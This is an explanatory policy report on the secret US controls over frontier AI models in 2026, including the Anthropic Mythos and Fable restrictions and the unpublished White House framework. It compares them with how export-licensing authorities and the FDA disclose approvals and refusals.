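Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again on 26 June. According to Axios, which also saw this letter, he allowed the company to restore access to Mythos 5 for "entities identified in Annex A", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. Fable 5 stayed restricted. Lutnick wrote that he was satisfied with the safeguards and that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards", which he didn't describe. He reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any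 time".

Annex A named the organisations granted access, as a public register would, but the government didn't publish it. An anonymous source told Reuters that the list covered more than 100 companies and institutions, many of them in the Fortune 500 (Fatimah, 2026, *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*). Anthropic described them only as US organisations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure". The government did not disclose how it had vetted them. A power company missing from the list could not tell whether officials had rejected it, never considered it, or started from a list of Anthropic's existing customers.

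On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic announced this in a post, which Willison (2026) reproduced, and promised to begin restoring access the next day. The controls had lasted 18 days, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Axios had noted after the partial release that it was unclear how Anthropic had resolved the government's concerns. That information matters to other developers at least as much as the original reason for the controls, because it would tell them what to fix before they received a letter of their own.

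### OpenAI's limited launch

While Anthropic was negotiating, OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6. In late June, OpenAI agreed to offer the new models only to partners the government had vetted. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) notes that OpenAI did this at the government's request and "without any public order". Neither the partners' names nor the criteria for choosing them became public. According to Axios, OpenAI complained that this kind of review was not sustainable. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he didn't like "the government picking the customers".

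OpenAI's case caused less disruption than Anthropic's but is harder to examine. The June letter to Anthropic was secret, but a reporter could still obtain it and a customer could ask a court to cancel it. When a company accepts a government request, there may be no order to obtain or challenge. If a hospital wanted GPT-5.6 in late June and couldn't get it, OpenAI and the government could each hold the other responsible, since the government made the request and OpenAI agreed to it.

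### Gold Eagle and the partner lists

On 14 July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse through which companies and agencies share newly found software flaws and coordinate repairs. Trump had called for such a body in the June order. The press release named no participating companies, terms or legal authority, according to Protect Democracy.

Three days later CNBC reported that Gold Eagle would have a second role. According to The Next Web's summary, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the partner lists for Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak would now need explicit government approval. One source said Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of approving which companies could use new models. A White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for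 AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily.

CNBC's sources said the government was approving customers, and the official denied that it approves releases, so both statements could be true. The word "voluntary" is also hard to take at face value after what happened to Anthropic. At the July hearing, a congressman asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler answered that BIS could restrict the spread of a model if its developer didn't follow the route in the executive order, and that the industry now understood this.

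If CNBC's sources were right, a security firm could meet every entry requirement that Anthropic and OpenAI publish and still fail a government test whose criteria it cannot read. Anthropic reviews requests for Specialized Access jointly with the government, which confirms some official involvement but doesn't establish that officials approve every other partner.

### The unpublished framework

On 3 August a White House official told reporters that the voluntary framework had been ready by the deadline. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The next day officials briefed invited companies at the White House. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports that the officials told the companies they would not release the framework, and that they planned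 a public event to promote it later that month.

The known details of the framework come from people briefed on the meetings. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks. A source told her that the last two terms have no clear definition. Models with public weights appear to fall outside the framework. Developers should hand over models that are nearly ready to launch, and officials from several parts of the administration will review them. During the review, the models stay in high-security environments with detailed access logs, and even the developer's employees may have limited access.

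Nobody outside the process seemed to know who the trusted partners were. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that it was unclear whether foreign governments could qualify. The European Union declined to comment, and the United Kingdom did not respond. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* suggested membership might be among "the hottest tickets in corporate America".

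The secrecy also works against the framework's purpose, because the scheme relies on companies volunteering. Semafor found concern in the industry that firms left out of the briefing would not submit their models because they knew too little about the process. Nolan reports that small developers and those that publish their weights expected customers to move towards "government-approved" models, but had no way of finding out how to get that approval or whether they were eligible.

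Some of the confusion may have come more from an unfinished rule than from secrecy. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 9 September, sources said it was still unclear how a company should engage the government, who has access to the models or reviews them, and what counts as a covered frontier model. One source summed up the definition as the government telling industry "you know what I mean". If officials haven't settled the definition, publishing the framework would make that clear to everyone, but it wouldn't tell a developer whether its model is covered.

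### The government's case for secrecy

Officials have explained very little. The White House did not answer Semafor's question about its reasons and declined to comment to Axios. The best-known statement came from an unnamed official, who said on 3 August that something being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast [it] to everyone". TechRadar reported that the White House argued some aspects of the evaluation legitimately need secrecy. The fuller case below combines these remarks with the text of the order, Kessler's testimony and arguments a reasonable defender of the policy would add.

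The case for secrecy is strongest for the tests. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to do well or badly on them, and one that knew the threshold could keep its model just below it. A foreign intelligence service would also learn which cyber abilities worry the NSA and how well it can measure them. The government's critics mostly accept this. Protect Democracy went to court to obtain the framework but said it was not asking for the classified benchmarks or thresholds.

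There is also a good case for protecting what developers submit, because an unreleased model is among the most valuable things an AI company owns. Trump's order anticipates confidentiality, intellectual-property and nondisclosure requirements, and few companies would volunteer without them. The case for protection applies to the submitted model and the technical findings about it, but not to the procedure for submitting one.

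It is harder to decide whether to publish the names of trusted partners. Some of Anthropic's Glasswing partners had asked for confidentiality because they feared attackers, and the government could have exposed more than 100 organisations to the same risk by publishing Annex A. But this risk comes from publishing the names, so it does not justify withholding the criteria for choosing partners.

Speed and flexibility are the arguments that best fit the government's behaviour in June. If the Commerce Department had announced a proposed restriction on Fable 5 and invited comments, the foreign users it was worried about would have had weeks to use the model. A private letter worked within ninety minutes. Kessler told the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security", and a defender of the government could add that any published definition of a dangerous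 model would be out of date within months. These arguments explain why the government might not give notice before it acts, but they are weaker reasons for staying silent afterwards, since Anthropic had switched both models off by that night. Publishing detailed reasons could still have helped attackers if other companies' models had the same problem, but a general description of the standard would have been much less risky.

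The order disclaims any licensing requirement, and the government maintains that it licenses nobody. But officials shut down one company's models ten days after the order, and in July they reminded the other companies that they could do it again. These actions weaken the argument that the framework is a private arrangement with willing companies and that there are therefore no official decisions to publish.

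### Attempts to get the rules published

On 7 August, Protect Democracy first sent requests to four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act, the US law that lets the public ask for government records. It asked for the framework's text, participants, terms and legal authority, and for similar details about Gold Eagle. Three weeks later, no agency had produced a record. Only the Office of the National Cyber Director had addressed the substance of the request, replying that it would need more than 20 days "due to limited resources".

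The group sued on 1 September and asked the court to make the agencies produce the records by the end of the month. It argued that developers release new models every few weeks, so a rule disclosed a year late would be of little use to anyone deciding what to do now. It also said that people further down the chain, such as clients of companies that build on these models, cannot know whether their suppliers have privileged access. The complaint presents one side's case, and it makes several claims, including its account of the OpenAI agreement, "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for things they believe but cannot yet prove. The group lacked proof partly because of the secrecy it was suing over.

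On 9 September a coalition of 28 organisations sent the president a letter led by two advocacy groups, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology. The signatories ranged from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. They asked the administration to publish the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details, but accepted that it might have legitimate reasons to withhold some portions. They argued that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could entrench those companies, and that Congress needed to see the framework while writing its own rules. Critics differ on how much the administration should publish. The coalition did not specifically ask for the names of the trusted partners, but Protect Democracy did ask for the identities of the participants.

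The day after the letter, CBS News reported that the White House still had not released the framework. On 13 October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still described it as unpublished and listed several unknowns, including which models it covers, who has seen it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. Neither the framework nor a list of trusted partners seems to have been published since.

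## How export licensing discloses its decisions

Governments decided who could buy dangerous technology long before AI companies did. In the United States, the Commerce Department licenses exports of dual-use items (goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses), and the State Department licenses most weapons exports. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021) dates the modern system to 1940, so officials have had more than eighty years to decide what to disclose. They publish detailed rules but almost none of their individual decisions, though a surprising amount of information about those decisions has become public anyway.

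### What happens to an application

Suppose a company in Ohio makes thermal cameras. Building inspectors use them to find heat leaks, and soldiers could use them to find people in the dark. A property firm in Malaysia wants to buy 200.

The company first looks up the camera on the Commerce Control List, a public catalogue that gives a code to each kind of controlled item, and checks whether items with that code need a licence for export to Malaysia. It also checks public lists of foreign firms that face extra restrictions. Anyone, including the buyer, can make the same checks.

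If the sale needs a licence, the company applies to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The application names the buyer, the final recipient and any middlemen, and gives the quantity, price and intended use. BIS has nine days to make a first check and pass the application to other departments, usually Defense, State and Energy, which have 30 days to respond. If they disagree, the case moves up through committees of increasingly senior officials and, in theory, to the president. The regulations allow 90 days for all of this. The public can't see any of this process, including whether a company applied or whether the departments disagreed.

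BIS can approve the sale, usually with conditions such as a ban on resale. It can return the application without a decision, for example because it is incomplete. It can also refuse, but it must first send the exporter a notice with the legal basis, any changes that might alter the outcome and, as far as national security allows, the specific considerations behind the refusal. The exporter has 20 days to reply and can appeal against a final refusal. The Malaysian firm has no such rights and depends on the exporter to tell it what happened. Anthropic and OpenAI promise refused applicants much less than BIS must give exporters.

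### The confidentiality rule

The secrecy comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The section of the U.S. Code headed *Enforcement* requires officials to withhold information they obtain in connection with a licence application, including the application, the licence itself, the decision on it and "information pertaining thereto", along with evidence from investigations. This also covers the conditions of a licence and the reasons for a decision, so the public sees only the rule and the totals.

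The one exception is that the Secretary of Commerce may release the information after determining that release is in the national interest. The Secretary therefore decides whether to release information that outsiders could use to criticise the Secretary's own department.

A journalist can't get around the rule with a freedom-of-information request. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, settled this in *Richard Lessner v. United States Department of Commerce* (1987). In 1985 Lessner had asked the Commerce Department for a list of companies and individuals with licences to export to the Soviet Union, and the department refused. Lessner argued that the export law of the time protected applications but not licences. The court ruled that successful applicants are still applicants, so the law protected their names too.

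The government suggested that Congress wanted the secrecy to shield exporters from harassment by people who disliked their customers. The judges thought it more likely that Congress wanted to stop competitors from combining an exporter's name with other public information to work out its business. This reason only partly applies to AI. In 1985, a list of firms licensed to sell to Moscow would have shown their rivals where the customers were. Rival hospitals would learn very little from a list of hospitals with access to a cyber model, although the list would interest attackers.

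The judgment also records the compromises that Congress rejected in 1979. One House proposal would have let the department keep publishing a daily list of newly licensed exports, giving the goods, value and destination but not the parties' names. Representative Dan Quayle proposed letting the public learn the type of goods, quantity, destination and end use after six months, while names and prices stayed secret. Lawmakers had therefore already considered partial and delayed disclosure. They chose near-total secrecy partly so that courts would not have to judge each item separately.

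The Commerce Department's *Exemption 3 Statutes* cites two later appeals court cases, from 2001 and 2003, under the same confidentiality clause. The 2018 law then removed Lessner's main argument by listing the licence itself among the protected records.

The secrecy mainly keeps licensing information from the public. The Justice Department's *Disclosure of Information Collected Under the Export Administration Act*, an opinion on the older law, concluded that Congress had not meant to stop the Commerce Department from sharing this information with other federal agencies. The 2018 law requires officials to share information that other enforcement agencies need.

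### Arms exports start from the opposite default

If the Ohio company made military gunsights, it would apply to the State Department, and the public could learn more. The department's rule, *Disclosure of information* in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), also keeps information about applications secret unless the Secretary of State finds that releasing it is in the national interest. But for issued licences, officials may not withhold the names of the countries or the types and quantities of weapons unless they determine that releasing them would be against the national interest.

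A reader could learn that the United States had licensed 200 gunsights of a certain type for Malaysia, but not who was selling or buying them. The same reader would learn nothing about a license for 200 thermal cameras. The law is more open about weapons, probably because arms sales often go to foreign governments, and voters have an interest in knowing which governments their country arms. Buyers of dual-use goods such as thermal cameras are more often private firms.

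Even for weapons, the right to know covers only approvals. The rule contains no matching presumption for refusals.

### What BIS publishes

BIS does publish some names, mostly those of companies it distrusts. Its best-known list is the Entity List, which names foreign firms, research institutes and individuals that need a licence for items they could otherwise buy without one. Each entry gives the name and address, the items affected and BIS's policy on licence requests, often a presumption of denial. BIS publishes a short reason for each listing in the Federal Register. A listed firm can ask to be removed.

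An entry on the list warns every exporter that sales to the listed firm will be difficult. It is not a refusal, because a firm can be listed without anyone having applied for a licence. The list has to be public because exporters need to know whom to avoid. It can grow quickly. The law firm Miller & Chevalier counts 82 additions in two sets of revisions during a period it describes as comparatively quiet.

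Listed firms also learn from publication that they need another way to buy. Senators on the Senate Banking Committee (2026) wrote in July that companies often use shell companies to evade controls, so BIS has to keep updating the list. In September 2025 BIS tried to address part of this problem by extending the restrictions to affiliates of listed firms, including unlisted ones. It suspended the change that November, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027. For now, exporters can therefore rely mainly on the published names, which makes it easier for listed firms to buy through unlisted subsidiaries.

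The list does not show which firms officials considered but left off. Broadband Breakfast's *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) reports that, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, three departments had wanted for months to add Megaspeed to an export control list. Megaspeed is a Singapore-based company that rents out computing power, and US investigators suspect it of diverting advanced chips to China. The public learned of this dispute only because Bessent complained about it.

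BIS also publishes penalties. When Seagate agreed in 2023 to pay $300 million for selling disk drives to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, BIS named both companies and described the sales. The public therefore knows far more about Seagate's unlicensed sales than about the sales that BIS licensed. *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that penalties are rising while the government's training and outreach for exporters have slowed.

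BIS reports yearly totals to Congress, including the number of applications and how many it approved, refused or returned. These totals cover tens of thousands of applications for everything from machine tools to chemicals, so they show little about the few contested ones.

### Letters to single companies

BIS must publish its general rules, but it can also impose a licence requirement on one company through an "is informed" letter, like the one Anthropic received in June 2026. Officials can send one when they see a risk that the goods will be put to a forbidden use. Each letter applies only to the company whose sales worry the government. Because the letters are private and take effect at once, buyers have no time to stock up.

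The recipients often publish the news themselves, because a listed company that hides a large loss from investors risks lawsuits. In August 2022 Nvidia, the American chip designer, disclosed in a filing to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, that the government now required a licence to export its A100 and H100 chips to China or Russia. In October, about six weeks after the letter, BIS published a general rule covering such chips.

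Nvidia revealed more in its filing of 15 April 2025. According to the company, the government had told it on 9 April that it needed a licence to send China its H20 chip, or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth (how fast a chip exchanges data with memory) or interconnect bandwidth (how fast it exchanges data with other chips). The government said it required the licence because the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. On 14 April officials added that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia expected charges of up to $5.5 billion for stock and purchase commitments. The day after Nvidia's filing, its competitor AMD disclosed that it expected charges of up to $800 million from the same controls.

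Investors learned the rule, the reason and the date within a week, but not the text of the letter or the evidence behind it. As far as anyone knows, the filings did not attract the attackers or cheats that critics of publication worry about. Chinese buyers would have noticed the missing chips anyway. When the government reversed its decision in July 2025, Nvidia was again the first to announce it, saying officials had assured the company they would grant licences.

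Synopsys, which makes chip-design software, disclosed in May 2025 that it had received a government letter restricting its exports to China, and it suspended its financial forecasts. In early July it announced that the government had withdrawn the restrictions. Companies have good reason to disclose both the start and the end of a restriction, since both move their share price.

This kind of disclosure depends on the size of the loss. A letter that costs a large company a few million dollars would probably never appear in a filing, and a private company has no public shareholders to inform. The filings also describe the government's decision in the company's words. Readers trying to judge whether the H20 posed a supercomputer risk have Nvidia's one-sentence summary of the concern but no government document to compare it with.

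### What Congress has released

Congress can see individual licences. Under the 2018 law, the chair or the senior opposition member of a committee with jurisdiction can request any licensing information, and the Commerce Department may not use the confidentiality rule to refuse. The committee may publish information that companies submitted in confidence only if the full committee determines that keeping it secret is against the national interest. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, can also get the records, but its staff may pass confidential details only to Congress.

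In October 2021 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted to publish licensing figures it had received from the Commerce Department that May. The figures covered suppliers of two Chinese companies on the Entity List, Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. Between 9 November 2020 and 20 April 2021, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approved 113 licences worth about $61 billion for Huawei's suppliers and 188 worth nearly $42 billion for SMIC's, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Approved Billions Worth of Export Licenses for Suppliers of Huawei, SMIC* (2021).

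Accounts differ on the approval rate for Huawei. A Reuters report carried by the Deccan Herald puts it at 69 per cent, and Export Compliance Daily at about 70. *BIS Releases Statistics on Export Licenses to Huawei and SMIC*, by the law firm Foley Hoag, gives 113 approvals out of 169 applications, or 67 per cent. Some accounts may have left out a few pending applications.

For SMIC, the choice between approval and denial rates matters more. Reuters reports that BIS approved more than nine in ten applications. Three years later, the committee's *Letter to Under Secretary Estevez re SMIC Export Control Enforcement* (2024) put the denial rate below 1 per cent. Both figures can be right, since BIS may have returned the remaining applications or not yet decided them. A critic can cite the low denial rate, while an official can point out that applications without approval did not lead to sales either.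 A decider that published refusal counts for an AI model would face the same problem with incomplete applications and would need to report them separately.

The dollar figures also overstate what happened. The Commerce Department objected that an "arbitrary snapshot" risked politicising licensing, and noted that exporters use only about half of all licences. Licences are generally valid for four years, so goods approved in a five-month period may ship over a much longer one. Reuters also found that 80 of the Huawei licences and 121 of the SMIC licences were for non-sensitive goods that needed a licence only because the buyer was on the Entity List. The department's objection to a snapshot is therefore fair, but it could have addressed the problem by publishing more, such as several years of figures sorted by how sensitive the goods were.

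The House Foreign Affairs Committee released another set of licensing figures in February 2023. *BIS Approved More than $23B of Tech Licenses to Blacklisted Companies* (2023) covers applications to sell to listed Chinese companies in the first three months of 2022. BIS denied 8 per cent of them.

The most detailed release came on 19 November 2026 and covers applications by Nvidia and AMD to sell AI chips to Chinese companies. The committee's announcement, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), describes it as the fullest public disclosure in the history of the 2018 law. Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell 3.4 million chips, and by 11 May BIS had approved 879,868 of them, about a quarter, across 21 applications, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026).

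This time the buyers' names became public. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists approvals of 75,000 Nvidia chips each for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. AMD had approval to sell another 75,000 to a Tencent subsidiary, which brings the group's total to 150,000, the same figure Broadband Breakfast gives. BIS marked the entries "Approved, not shipped", and Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping these chips to China.

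After the release, critics could point out that the Pentagon has linked Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD to the Chinese military. BIS could reply that it had published the rule in January, with extra security conditions for applicants, and had a "long track record of transparency with Congress" about both approvals and rejections. The rule required, among other things, that the exports not reduce supply to American customers and that an independent US laboratory test the chips. Readers can now compare that rule with a list of results, but without BIS's reasons they still can't tell how it concluded that a given buyer met the conditions.

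The law requires the full committee to decide whether to release information that companies submitted in confidence. The committee voted in 2021, but the 2026 announcement presents the release as Mast's use of his own authority and does not mention a vote. Whether or not the committee voted in 2026, exporters have learned that a confidential licence can become public when the politics change. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026), a Reuters report, called the release unusual and noted that it came during heightened scrutiny of the administration.

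### Public Law 119-34

Before August 2025, a congressional committee had to ask for export licensing data. The *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act* (2025), Public Law 119-34, now requires the Commerce Department to report this data to the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee at least once a year. President Trump signed it on 19 August 2025. The application itself doesn't change. The law firm Akin's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025) notes that the law doesn't require any amendment to the export regulations.

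The law covers only applications to export to recipients that are in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Venezuela, and are also on the Entity List or BIS's list of military end users. For each application, the department reports who applied, what the item is, who would receive it and where, its estimated value, the date and the decision. It also reports the date, place and result of any end-use check, in which US officials verify whether a buyer is using the goods as promised. It leaves out anything that could jeopardise an investigation.

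Congress exempted all of this from public disclosure except the totals. It did not require anyone to publish the totals, so the public gets them only if the department or a committee chooses to release them.

The law also requires BIS to report its decisions to Congress but not the reasons for them, which its Senate sponsors wanted. Steptoe, a law firm, quotes the sponsors' complaint that BIS was not transparent about approved licences, exported products and "the rationale behind its decisions". A legislator who reads that BIS approved a $10 million sale to a listed company will still have to ask BIS why.

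The law's coverage is also narrow. It does not cover a company just because the Pentagon lists it as having alleged military ties. Sales to Alibaba, for instance, would count only if BIS had put Alibaba on one of its own lists. The law could therefore miss many of the chip licences that caused the argument in November.

Exporters still objected. Troutman Pepper Locke, another law firm, warned that suppliers might learn that their parts were going to restricted buyers and refuse to provide them, even when the sale was lawful. Banks might scrutinize the exporter more closely, and the estimated values on applications can mislead readers who lack context. The firm suggested that some companies would move production abroad to avoid BIS's control, though it also thought the law would cover only a tiny share of applications.

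Luciano Racco, a trade lawyer at Foley Hoag, told Export Compliance Daily that if the report leaked, a company could sue, but "the damage at that point has already been done". He also expected BIS to take longer over applications it had to report, because staff would know that Congress would read the results. The sponsors may have wanted that closer checking. These predictions come from people who advise exporters. It is also not clear that a supplier who would object to a sale is better off not knowing about it. But the fear of leaks looks more reasonable after November 2026, when a committee published buyers' names from the same kind of record.

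The first report was due by 19 August 2026, but the public can't tell whether BIS delivered it. The law doesn't require anyone to announce that a report has arrived, and it makes the duty to report subject to available funding. The tables that Mast released don't settle this, since BIS dated them 11 May and organised them around two chip companies.

### The British figures

The United Kingdom also keeps exporters' names confidential, but it publishes much more about its decisions. Every quarter the Export Control Joint Unit, the government body that handles export licensing, reports how many licences it has issued, refused and revoked for each destination, with their value and a summary of the goods. The figures cover dual-use items as well as weapons. Once a year the government also reports how many refusals it based on each of its published licensing criteria, such as the risk that a buyer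 will divert the goods or use them for repression.

A reader can therefore see that officials refused some sales to a particular country, roughly what the goods were, and which concerns led to refusals across the year. Because the figures are published on a schedule, nobody can accuse the government of choosing a convenient period to report. Parliament and the press also receive them at the same time, which makes it harder for one party to release only the part that suits it. The buyer's government can read the figures too.

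The published values of British licences leave out part of the trade, because some licences are open and let an exporter ship many consignments without stating a total value in advance. The values can also include goods that never leave the country, because a British licence, like an American one, only permits an export.

If the thermal camera company were in Leeds instead of Ohio, and officials refused its sale to Malaysia, the next quarterly figures would show one more refusal for Malaysia. The figures would not name the company, but another British camera maker deciding whether a Malaysian order was worth an application would know that officials had recently refused at least one for that country.

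## How drug regulators disclose approvals and refusals

American export officials keep both their approvals and their refusals secret. Drug regulators are more open, and some publish refusals with the company's name and the reasons. For decades, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a medicine can be sold in the United States, published its reasoning only when it approved a drug. In 2025 it began publishing refusals as well, but the policy has run into problems since.

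### The old American rule

A drug company applies to the FDA with its trial results and a description of how it makes the product. If the FDA can't approve the application as it stands, it sends the company a complete response letter. The letter describes the problems with safety, effectiveness or manufacturing, and often what would solve them (Wicks and Butler, 2025, *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy?*). The company can then fix the problems or withdraw the application.

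These refusals are common and often temporary. RAPS, a professional association for people who work on such applications, cites an estimate that 37 per cent of drugs and biologics (medicines made from living organisms) received a refusal letter in the review cycle from 2018 to 2022. The FDA turned down the antidepressant gepirone in 2002, for example, and approved it in 2023.

Under a 2007 law, the FDA must post its review file for a drug with a new active ingredient within 30 days of approving it. The file includes any earlier letters refusing approval, called complete response letters, with trade secrets removed. Until 2025, these letters stayed secret if the FDA never approved the drug. *FDA to publish CRLs 'promptly' as drugs are rejected* (Eglovitch, 2025) quotes an FDA regulation that barred the agency from even disclosing that an unapproved application existed, unless someone had already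 made its existence public.

The public could therefore read the most about refusals that the FDA had later reversed, which mattered least. For other refusals, people depended on what the company disclosed. Stock-market rules require listed companies to tell investors about a refusal, but BioPharma Dive notes that they typically shared limited information and sometimes left out the FDA's more damaging comments.

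### How Europe publishes refusals

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses drugs for the European Union, and the European Commission makes the final decision. The EMA follows the same timetable for approvals and refusals. According to Worst Pills, Best Pills, an American consumer group's newsletter, the EMA publishes a question-and-answer document about a refusal on the Friday after the meeting where it recommended refusing the drug. It publishes the full documentation two weeks after the Commission's decision.

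When a company withdraws an application, the EMA also usually publishes either its assessment or a question-and-answer document. *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters* (Craven, 2026) reports this in its summary of a comparison of the EMA and the FDA by Gabriela Lenarczyk and colleagues. A company that expects a refusal therefore can't count on avoiding publicity by withdrawing first.

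European regulators write their documents for outsiders, while an American letter is the message the company received. The letter is more detailed, and readers can be sure the FDA didn't reword its reasons for the public. But it is harder to follow, especially with passages blacked out, and it gives only the FDA's side.

### What companies left out

In 2015 FDA staff published a study in the BMJ, a medical journal, that checked whether each reason the FDA gave in its refusal letters also appeared in the company's press release. The staff had access to these letters, which most outsiders could not get. The study covered 61 of them, called complete response letters, from 2008 to 2013, 48 for drugs and 13 for biologics.

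The FDA refusal letters contained 687 reasons, or about eleven each. Companies' press releases covered 93 of them, about 14 per cent, according to *An Incomplete Response*, an October 2026 column in Life Science Leader by Josh Morrison of the advocacy group 1Day Sooner. Bloomberg (2025) reported that companies issued no press release for almost one refusal in five. Companies omitted 85 per cent of the FDA's concerns about safety and effectiveness and 40 per cent of its demands for a new trial, according to HMP Global Learning Network.

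The 14 per cent figure is the best known and probably the least useful, because it counts every reason equally. A company that reported the decisive flaw in its drug but left out ten minor ones would score badly without having misled anyone. Omitting a demand for a new trial is much harder to excuse. A trial can take years and cost more than a small company has, so both patients and investors would want to know.

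The study's lead author, Peter Lurie, was then an associate commissioner at the FDA. He now runs the Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), which campaigned for the FDA to release the letters and welcomed their release in *FDA releases denial letters for unapproved drugs, a step toward transparency*. His views don't alter the counts, but they are a reason for outsiders to repeat the study, which they could not do for unapproved drugs while the letters were secret.

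### Why the FDA waited

An FDA task force had proposed publishing the letters in 2010. The eye-care company Bausch+Lomb objected that they could reveal confidential details of trial design, while the British drug maker GSK gave qualified support, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability*. The FDA didn't act on the proposal. Scott Gottlieb, who led the agency in President Trump's first term, supported publication at his confirmation hearing and then dropped the idea. "Issue for us was never industry objections; it was FDA resources," he wrote later, because staff would have had to remove secrets from every letter.

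The FDA also used to hold that it would have to change its regulations before it could publish refusals, because publishing a refusal reveals that there was an application (CSPI, 2026).

### Publication begins

On 10 July 2025 the FDA published a database of more than 200 complete response letters from 2020 to 2024 and called it "radical transparency". All the letters concerned drugs that it had since approved, and Wicks and Butler found that the vast majority were already in the review files on its website. But the database made them easier to find, and some review files had been slow to appear after job cuts at the agency.

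The FDA made the larger change on 4 September, when it released 89 letters, issued since 2024, about applications that were still pending or that companies had withdrawn. It promised to publish new letters promptly after sending them, with the company's name but without trade secrets, confidential commercial information or personal details. It argued that other developers would avoid common mistakes, patients and doctors would understand the decisions better, and companies would give investors the full context.

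The lawyers Wicks and Butler report in *Radical Transparency, Act II* (2025) that, in practice, the FDA left most of the criticism of trials and statistics readable but blacked out most of the criticism of manufacturing, where a company's formulas and methods appear.

Some companies objected immediately. Fierce Biotech reported that Capricor Therapeutics, whose cell therapy for a muscle-wasting disease was among the refusals, complained that the FDA had given it no warning and had misinterpreted its data. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *FDA Makes Good on Promise to Publish CRLs for Unapproved Drugs* (2025), mentions a company that reacted by promising to post its preliminary answer to its refusal letter. This would let readers compare the two accounts, which was rarely possible under the old system.

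### The petition

On 20 April 2026 the law firm Covington & Burling filed a citizen petition, a formal request that anyone can make to the FDA, for an unnamed drug company. The company wanted the FDA to warn companies before publishing their letters, give them ten days to object, and explain in writing if it published anyway. It also argued that the FDA should stop publishing the letters altogether.

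According to *CRL Release Update* (Dickos and Butler, 2026), the company argued that publication broke the Freedom of Information Act, the Trade Secrets Act and the FDA's own regulations. It also argued that the agency had reversed a long-standing practice without acknowledging the change, explaining it properly or considering companies that had relied on confidentiality when they applied.

The lawyers also counted 127 letters about unapproved applications in the FDA's database. At least 36 of them, more than a quarter, revealed applications whose existence had not been disclosed before, which seems to be exactly what the regulation forbade. In almost half the letters, the FDA had not removed substantive information about the faults it found. The lawyers argued that four of these disclosed detailed clinical information of real value to competitors. These figures come from one party to the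 dispute, but anyone can check them against the public letters.

The company complained that publication gives competitors, for free, information that another company spent months and a lot of money obtaining. It took the FDA's claim that publication would help developers avoid unproductive approaches as an admission that publication helps rivals. It also feared that a discouraging letter would drive away investors and lead a company to abandon a drug whose problems it could have fixed.

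Supporters of publication accept that the letters help other developers and see this as the point of publishing them. In *Who Owns the FDA's Thinking?*, learninghealthadam argues that secrecy hid some of the agency's most important thinking about how to develop drugs. The two sides disagree less about the effects of publication than about who owns the reasons for a refusal. The company paid for the trial, but public officials wrote the criticism of it. If another company reads the letter and designs a better trial, the first company loses some of its lead and patients may get a better drug sooner.

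At a conference in June, Eva Temkin, a lawyer at Arnold & Porter, argued that publication could also hinder discussion between companies and the FDA, according to RAPS's *Expert*. Nobody seems to have measured this effect, but it is plausible. The consultant Steven Grossman told BioSpace that knowing the letters would be public would change how companies write their submissions and how the FDA writes its letters. He expects everyone to adjust within two years. But if officials become more guarded, the published letters will be less informative than the secret ones were.

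### Pause, resumption and another apparent pause

The FDA stopped publishing refusals within days of the petition, without announcing that it had done so. For more than two months, the newest refusal in the database was the one sent to the drug maker AbbVie on 22 April. In early July, a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, confirmed to Fierce Biotech that the agency had "temporarily paused" the policy.

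On 10 July the FDA posted a new batch of complete response letters (CRLs). Fierce Biotech counted 14 letters, and BioCentury's *FDA resumes CRL releases, citing ‘commitment to transparency’* (2026) counted 16. One concerned a refusal that the company had announced the same day, so the agency can evidently publish quickly when it chooses to.

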